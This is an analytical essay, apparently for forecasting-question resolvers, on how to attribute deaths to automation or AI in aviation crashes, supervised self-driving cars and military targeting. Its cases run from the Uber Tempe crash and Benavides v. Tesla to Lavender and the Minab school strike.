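Eterevsky's question about $1 billion in losses excludes ordinary software bugs, so MCAS would not qualify, even though each crash killed more than 100 people. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. MCAS might meet Carlini's much broader definition, because it moved the tail without a command from the pilots. He probably didn't have such simple software in mind, but a trader could argue that it counts.

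The Metaculus commenter was therefore right to ask about MCAS. If Boeing had used a small neural network to decide when to lower the nose, the crashes could have been identical, but they would count under many more questions. A crash report might not settle whether a system was AI, since investigators care about what the system did and may have little reason to classify it. A question writer can avoid a dispute by stating whether fixed-rule automation counts and naming MCAS as an example.

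### Recordings that did not settle the cause

EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to lead the investigation because the plane came down in international waters, but it asked the US to do so. Searchers recovered the flight-data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder.

In March 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's movements of the flight controls but did not determine why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority denied that he had deliberately crashed the plane and argued that a mechanical fault in the tail controls could explain the dive, and the two countries have never agreed on the cause.

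Both agencies had the recordings, so better access to evidence would not have settled their disagreement. A question based on the lead investigator's report would resolve according to the American finding. If a finding by "a government agency" were sufficient, the question could resolve either way, depending on which agency the resolver chose.

### Air India 171

The investigation of Air India flight 171 is unfinished. The Boeing 787 crashed into a medical college's hostel complex less than a minute after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

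On 12 July 2025, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) released a preliminary report on the Air India crash. According to Roy, in *Air India crash probe nearing completion*, the engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" shortly after takeoff, but the investigators did not establish why. The report also describes one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denying that he had. Lazar (2026), in *Remembering AI-171*, criticises this passage for casting suspicion on a pilot without giving the full conversation. Lazar knew the captain, but his complaint about the missing context is fair.

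On the first anniversary of the crash, the Bureau responded to such readings by saying that the preliminary report set out early facts and was never meant to assign blame or liability, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026).

More evidence about the switches has since emerged, but it has not settled the cause. In July 2026 the government told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). IANS' *Air India Crash* (2026) reports that the investigators were still examining the thrust control module in Seattle. They had also completed a "psychological autopsy", an inquiry into a dead person's state of mind, but the court filing did not name the person examined, according to CNA's *Air India crash probe enters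 final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026).

The Federation of Indian Pilots has offered a competing explanation. Chitra, in *FPJ Exclusive*, reports that the group's simulator tests suggested the switches had stayed in "run" during the first seconds of the flight, and that engineers suspected a systems or electrical failure. The Federation has an interest in clearing the crew, and a simulator can show that a failure is possible without showing that it happened. The switches' locking mechanism was sound, which counts somewhat against the switches moving accidentally but doesn't rule out an electrical fault elsewhere.

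Outsiders may never be able to check the most important evidence, the cockpit voice recordings. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that the Bureau considers itself legally barred from disclosing them to the public or to any outside committee. The government said in July that it would give India's Supreme Court a sealed draft of the final report in early October. On 18 November it told the court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for another two to three weeks, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The final report was still unpublished then, more than 17 months after the crash.

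No one can yet give a well-supported answer to a question about whether automation caused this crash. If the investigators conclude that a pilot moved the switches, the answer will almost certainly be No. If they find that an electronic fault cut off the fuel, automation could be a but-for cause and perhaps the primary one. The resolver would still have to decide whether the 787's control software counts as AI. It probably would not under any definition that excludes software that follows fixed rules.

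## Driver or automation in road deaths

The software in self-driving cars is more clearly AI than the software in airliners. It uses machine learning to recognise what is on the road, and Carlini's question explicitly counts deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault. But in many disputed deaths, a person was in the driver's seat to supervise the software.

### Assistance and automation

A driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. From Level 3 upwards, driving is automated: the software does the whole task under certain conditions. A person must still take over at Level 3 when the system signals, but not at Levels 4 and 5, which include Waymo's robotaxis that carry passengers with no one at the wheel.

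Test cars are harder to classify. In 2018 Uber was testing cars that could drive themselves along mapped routes, but it paid operators to watch them and intervene in emergencies. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies these cars as Level 3.

If a supervised car crashes because of a software error, the supervisor has usually failed to catch the error, so the error and the supervisor's failure are both but-for causes of the crash. The software can also make that failure more likely, because people watch a machine less closely when it rarely goes wrong, which researchers call automation complacency.

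Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its supervisor misses one error in 100, so the car crashes once every million miles. An improved version makes an error only every 100,000 miles, but the bored supervisor now misses one in five, so the car crashes every 500,000 miles. The software makes a tenth as many errors, but the car crashes twice as often. A resolver who looked at these crashes one by one would find an inattentive person in each, and could overlook that supervising the system made people inattentive.

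### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, struck Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

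| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
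| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so it began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software had detected her in good time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to predict that she was walking towards the car's lane. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

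Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision. By then, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, a newer version of its software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Both companies had reasons to want good results, and Volvo's model assumed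 perfect sensors, but the simulations are fairly strong evidence that better software would have saved her.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, could probably have saved her too. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting and prevent the crash.

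Vasquez's lawyers gave a different account, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the show played on her personal phone, which was on the passenger seat. If so, Uber might deserve more of the blame, but she was still not watching the road.

### What the investigators and courts decided

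The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency.
- Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles well enough.

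About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

The official statement of causes names only people and organisations. It omits the software's failure to recognise Herzberg, whom it misclassified for more than five seconds. Elsewhere the report criticises Uber for not managing the risks of the software's limitations, and the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that automation "played a significant part". If a larger disaster led to similar findings, a resolver using PV50's criteria could conclude that investigators had attributed it entirely to human error, even if the software had made a similar mistake.

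Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but, as Jones Day (2019) points out, did not explain why. A prosecutor may decline a case for many reasons unrelated to causation, so the letter is poor evidence about what caused the death. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

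In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the Maricopa County Superior Court gave her three years of supervised probation (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk, whether or not they are harmed. Her conviction is therefore not a finding that she caused the death, though a resolver could easily read it as one.

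### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and her family and Angulo, who survived, later sued Tesla.

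The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had not given adequate warnings. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported that Tesla owed $200 million in punitive damages under the judgment, on top of compensatory damages of over $42 million. The compensatory damages were Tesla's 33% share of the victims' losses, which the jury must therefore have valued at roughly $130 million. The jury did not divide the punitive damages because they were meant to punish Tesla.

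The resolution of a question with a $100 million damage threshold would depend on which figure the resolver used. The full losses of $130 million would exceed the threshold, but Tesla's share of them would not. The $243 million total would also exceed it, but only because it includes punitive damages, which do not measure harm to the victims. The best figure is therefore $130 million, unless the question explicitly counts fractional shares.

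Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026). If that limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), and there seems to have been no ruling since.

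The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. Even if true, this mainly concerns what the law can require of a manufacturer. If one of the missing features would have stopped the car in time, its absence was a but-for cause, regardless of what other companies were selling.

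The brief's other main point, which bears more directly on causation, is that automatic braking might not have helped because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver-assistance features. This is a good objection about the third feature but a weaker one about the other two, which might have kept him from relying on Autopilot.

The court could reverse the verdict on the ground that Florida law did not require these features, without deciding whether they would have saved Benavides. That would change the answer to a question based on legal fault, but might not change the answer to one based on the but-for test.

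### Which tests a 33% share passes

The jury's 33% is a share of responsibility, not a probability of causation. Under Florida law, a manufacturer is liable only if a defect or inadequate warning caused the injury, so any share above zero implies the jury found a causal link.

The jury assigned this share of fault to Tesla, not to Autopilot. Part of it could be for inadequate warnings, so the software's share may be smaller.

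The table does not account for the size of the two crashes, and it follows the jury's verdict for the second. For Tempe, the comparison is with Uber's later software.

| Test | Uber's software in Tempe | Autopilot in Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Yes | Yes, if the defect was in the software |
| A substantial factor | Yes | Yes |
| A proximate cause | Probably, since hitting a pedestrian is an obvious risk of such software | Yes, if Tesla's responsibility counts as Autopilot's |
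| A primary cause | Open | Open |
| The primary cause | No, on the NTSB's finding | No |
| The primary cause, by legal or moral fault (Carlini) | Probably not | No |
| The cause, unless entirely human error (PV50) | Open, depending on whether Uber's failings count as human error | Yes |
| The sole cause | No | No |

The phrase "a primary cause" is difficult to apply to the Tesla crash. A third of the responsibility is too much to call minor, but it is also the smaller of only two shares. Resolvers could therefore disagree unless the criteria allow a primary cause to be less important than another cause.

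### Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated Autopilot on a much larger scale. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes reported through August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation.

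The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it did. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse", meaning misuse that the maker could have expected and designed against, played an apparent role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls and warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

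Under the definitions used for AI harm, these crashes are accidents, not misuse, because the drivers were not trying to hurt anyone. But the Chamber's brief uses "misuse" to argue that McGee, not Tesla, was responsible for the crash, and NHTSA used almost the same word to criticise Tesla's design. A forecasting question that excludes "misuse" should define the term as deliberate harm, or a resolver could exclude most deaths involving driver assistance.

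### Deaths with a system on, deaths investigated and deaths attributed

The 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA counted killed 14 people. Fourteen is probably the best number for a question about deaths to which Autopilot contributed before September 2023, but it is a minimum, because some of the crashes that investigators set aside lacked data. The agency didn't rank the causes, so on this evidence Autopilot could have been "the primary cause" of anywhere from 0 to 14 deaths. The verdict over Benavides's death held Tesla partly responsible, but it doesn't establish that Autopilot was the leading cause.

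Official tables can lead readers to count too many deaths or too few. NHTSA's 2024 summary lists deaths by source, such as complaints and reports from Tesla. These figures add up to 26, but the correct total is 14 because several sources reported the same deaths. NHTSA's summary of an earlier inquiry describes a driver's death in Florida in May 2016 with Autopilot on, but its table of incidents lists no deaths.

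It can also be unclear whether a system was on. Vasquez switched off Uber's system 0.02 seconds before impact by taking the steering wheel. Read literally, a question about deaths "with a self-driving system engaged at the time of the collision" would exclude Herzberg's death. Federal rules avoid this problem by requiring companies to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. That is sensible for collecting reports, but it also includes crashes in which the driver had deliberately taken over.

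In Texas, a Tesla crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Autopilot was involved in some sense, but this finding points to the driver as the cause. It doesn't rule out a contribution from the design, because McGee was also pressing the accelerator and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible.

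Driverless cars can also be involved in a death without causing it. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo robotaxi, and killed a person in another vehicle. A count of deaths in crashes involving driverless cars would include this death.

Uber's records show how much involvement and fault can differ. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In two more, a pedestrian vandalised the car while it was stopped. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other, the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

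An Uber car was the striking vehicle in two of the incidents, about 5%, and a person was steering in one of them. The software could still share the blame for the other incidents. A car that brakes unexpectedly, for example, may be partly responsible when someone hits it from behind, so a resolver would need the details of each crash.

### Whom people blame

Resolvers may also be biased toward blaming the person when a person and a machine both make mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to divide the blame for imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver, and either could be a human or a machine. The secondary driver could intervene, as Vasquez was supposed to.

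When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine sharing control both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Crashes of supervised cars usually involve mistakes by both, because the software makes an error and the person fails to correct it.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, thinks the public "and perhaps the courts" would tend to absolve the technology and its manufacturers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. The evidence about courts is weaker, because the participants read short invented cases, while jurors hear weeks of evidence and judge a company's decisions as well as the machine's behaviour.

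Marketing can push jurors the other way, towards blaming the company. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that jurors might be readier to blame designers who had advertised their cars as autonomous. It describes a 2016 Tesla video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The verdict is consistent with that suggestion, although the jury assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla.

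The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over from an autopilot.

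The idea partly fits the Tempe crash. Vasquez was the only person convicted, while Uber faced no charges, although it had removed the second operator and rarely checked the recordings. But Vasquez had more control than the term suggests, since she could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road. Her fault, even if serious, would not make Uber's software any less of a cause.

When a person and a machine have both made mistakes, a resolver will probably put more of the blame on the person. The NTSB's finding on Tempe, the Benavides verdict and the experiment all suggest this. Traders should be cautious about expecting a Yes on any question that requires AI to be "the primary cause" of deaths in supervised cars. The bias should matter less under a but-for test, but resolvers could still treat a driver's obvious negligence as if it ruled out every other cause. They can guard against this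 by writing down what the software got wrong, and whether correct behaviour would have prevented the death, before they consider what the driver was doing.

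## Commander or targeting system in military deaths

Missile crews usually intend to kill people, which drivers almost never do. If an army uses AI to find and kill enemy soldiers, the deaths fit the definition of misuse even if they are lawful, because people are deliberately using AI to do harm. If the army hits a school that its planners mistook for a barracks, the attack was deliberate but nobody meant to kill children. The software may have worked as designed, but the records that would show this are usually secret.

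Military deaths involving AI can arise in four ways:

- A person chooses a target, AI helps to find or hit it, and the people who die are the ones the commander meant to kill.
- A person chooses the wrong target, perhaps after misreading a computer display.
- Software recommends the wrong target and a person approves it.
- A weapon fires without anyone having approved that shot.

Outsiders rarely know which of these happened. In 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning had helped identify the targets of air strikes in Iraq. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, this was the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, but a resolver who knows only that AI helped find the targets can't tell whether the AI made the mistake.

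### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, tracking and weapons control. The Aegis recordings survived, so investigators could compare them with what the crew had reported.

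| | Aegis recordings | Crew reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude shortly before launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 455 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, suggesting an F-14 fighter |

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. An operator had probably picked up the military signal from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the evidence fit that expectation. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire.

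Admiral William Crowe, then America's most senior officer, reviewed the report and called Iran's actions "the proximate cause" of the disaster because Iran had let an airliner fly over a battle. Crowe was judging his own side, and a resolver who relied on his phrase would conclude that neither Rogers nor Aegis was a proximate cause.

David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, had judged that the aircraft was no threat and later criticised the Vincennes for its aggressiveness. In 1992 *Newsweek* reported that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters, which the Navy's public account had left out.

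Other critics blamed the display because the large Aegis screens did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a small screen and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe himself recommended studying a clearer display. Aegis could therefore have measured everything correctly and still have contributed to the deaths. If an arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing would have stopped Rogers from firing, its absence was a but-for cause of the deaths, even though he chose the target.

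### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between these incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

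The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The plane did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The British board of inquiry listed several contributing factors, including classification criteria that were too broad and training that did not prepare crews to spot false alarms. The battery also lacked its communications equipment, so the crew couldn't check with others who had a fuller picture of the airspace.

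The software misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the operators had been ordered to ready their launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, people enabled the launch but nobody ordered the system to fire, whereas the Tornado's crew died after people accepted a wrong classification.

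In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control and improving identification. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error could cause deaths.

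John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, warned that people are bad at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the last moment. This makes it less likely that a better crew would have saved the Tornado. Better classification rules probably would have saved it, so the software is a strong candidate for a but-for cause in both shootdowns. But like the software in older airliners, it followed rules that engineers had written, so it would not count as AI under most current questions.

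### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that Israel's army had used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that Lavender used machine learning to rate how likely people were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

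According to the sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were correct, and then let officers treat the system's output almost as an order. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and said he had "zero added-value as a human". At that speed, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

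The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the conditions of international law and the army's own directives.

Both sides agree that the system existed and that people used it in intelligence work, but they disagree about whether it made the initial judgment and whether the reviews were real. The sources gave detailed and similar accounts, but their names and the army's records are secret, so outsiders can't verify the error rate or how common 20-second reviews were.

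Even if the 10% error rate is right, it isn't enough to calculate how many people died because Lavender misidentified them. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 wrongly marked people, but the army did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate also excludes bystanders. The sources said that commanders had at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. If Lavender had identified the militant correctly, those civilians died because of the commanders' rule and the decision to attack, not because of a classification error.

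The counterfactual baseline is just as uncertain. Human analysts would have made mistakes too, perhaps at a higher rate, but they could not have produced so many targets so quickly. AI can therefore increase wrongful deaths even if it lowers the error rate. For example, if analysts produce 1,000 targets a month with a 15% error rate, and a system produces 5,000 with a 10% error rate, the number of wrong targets rises from 150 to 500 a month.

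### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the southern city of Minab. The school stood at the edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

The death toll remains uncertain. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a local prosecutor counted 156 dead and a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave 168, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the number at at least 175. All four figures exceed the 100-death threshold in Eterevsky's question about $1 billion in losses, so its resolver would not need to choose between them.

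President Trump at first said Iran had carried out the strike, without offering evidence, according to ProPublica. By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had pointed to an American "targeting error". In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. But the US has not formally accepted responsibility. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a reported plan to withhold them until after the midterm elections.

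The UN mission published its own findings in September. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, it concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the missiles had not strayed from the compound next door. It considered outdated intelligence and poor checking the most likely explanation. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by acting recklessly. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission as calling this conduct "beyond mere negligence". The US rejects these findings. The mission's chair acknowledged in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that her team had no access to Iran and that further investigation was needed.

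Many people suspected AI from the start, because the US was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System. This program, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and can suggest targets. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials confirmed the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran.

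*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues against this suspicion. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades. Analysts had missed public information about the school, along with satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

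Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. They said some staff at Central Command had trusted such recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises this reporting, adds that Bloomberg did not find that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

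The two accounts are compatible. People could have left a wrong label in the records, Maven could have passed it on as a recommendation, and other people could have accepted it without checking. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation, so their account deserves more weight on what Maven did, but it does not suggest that the error began with Maven.

Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times is popular but weak evidence against Maven. In that data, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts identified 84%. The figures are old and measure object recognition in images, so they do little to explain why a building mislabelled in a database became a target.

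Several facts that a resolver would need are unconfirmed:

- which part of Maven recommended the school, and whether it was machine learning or a simple search of the database
- whether anyone reviewed the site in the last day or two before the strike, and for how long
- whether planners without Maven would have attacked the school that day
- whether the US believed that a senior Iranian commander was there, as Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the UN mission found

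Some published descriptions are far more confident. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack, although the site warns that its entries are not the OECD's official views. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause, but the article lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside reliance on AI. A resolver who only searched headlines for the word "AI" could easily get this case wrong.

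### How common clauses treat these cases

Eterevsky's question on Manifold gives a strike by AI-led military hardware as an example of an incident that counts. The strike must be "unintended by its operators", and it must be one that would not have happened if people had directed it manually. Minab is hard to judge under both conditions. The operators intended to hit the building but presumably did not intend to hit a school, so the strike meets the first condition only if "unintended" refers to the children's deaths rather than to the strike itself.

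The condition about manual direction depends on what the planners would have done without Maven. They might have relied on the same wrong label and chosen the same building. But a slower process might have given someone time to notice the school, or moved the strike to a night when the school was empty. If they would still have hit the school during lessons four times out of five, the probability of causation for Maven is one in five. Nobody outside the Pentagon has the evidence to estimate that probability well.

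The rogue-AI question excludes cases where AI was merely a tool. That exclusion covers Iran Air 655 and any attack on an intended target. It probably covers Minab too, because, according to every detailed account so far, people made the final decision.

The table shows the result of applying each of these three clauses separately, assuming that each event is large enough and that the software counts as AI. The second assumption is doubtful for Aegis and Patriot.

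| Event | Strike "unintended by its operators" | Excluded because AI was merely a tool | Would not have happened if directed manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps kill an intended target | No | Yes | Open, since AI may have found the target |
| Iran Air 655 | No, though the crew meant to hit a fighter | Yes | Doubtful, since the captain chose the target |
| Tornado | No, though the crew meant to hit a missile | Open | Probably |
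| F/A-18 | Yes, on Scharre's account | No | Yes |
| Person wrongly marked by Lavender | Open | Yes on the army's account, open on the sources' | Open |
| Minab | Open | Probably | Open |

The F/A-18 case is the only one that clearly qualifies under all three clauses, and one person died in it. Most deaths from AI in war will probably involve targets that a person approved, so a question with these clauses could resolve No even if AI had a large effect on who died.

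Manifold's question about 1,000 deaths takes nearly the opposite approach. It mentions weapons and counts deliberate deaths, so an AI weapon that killed only the soldiers its commanders intended to kill could qualify. One trader cited the war in Ukraine as a reason to expect a Yes. The report must still identify AI as a primary cause, which is hard to conclude about a weapon that did what its commander wanted.

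### Whether a quick approval breaks the causal link

Treating human approval as an intervening act that makes the person the cause instead of the AI system would exclude AI from nearly every strike that a person approved. A defender of the system might make this argument even when someone approved its wrong recommendation within seconds.

There is a strong case that commanders remain a cause, because they can refuse a recommendation and they decide how long reviewers have, what evidence reviewers see and how many civilian deaths to accept. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Armies can clearly attack the wrong people without AI. Blaming the software could also let commanders avoid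 questions about staff cuts and old records.

The opposing view is that a nominal approval changes little. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with 20 seconds and no other evidence might reject five of the wrong ones, while a reviewer with an hour and separate intelligence might reject 80. A person approved every strike in both cases, but the hurried reviewer missed 95 of the 100 errors. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the project that produced Maven, told Albergotti that armies risk relying too much on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review".

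Legal theory gives this view some support. Hart and Honoré argued that a later human act breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed. An officer who approves an attack because software has wrongly identified a civilian as a militant acts deliberately but isn't properly informed. A hurried approval is also easy to foresee, because the purpose of a recommendation is to get someone to act on it.

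The disagreement between the two views matters mainly for identifying the primary cause. If a correct recommendation and a proper review would each have saved the victims on its own, both the software's error and the failure to review were but-for causes. The commander who allowed only 20 seconds for review may have been another. The commander will often be the better answer for the primary cause, because the commander chose both the software and the speed of review.

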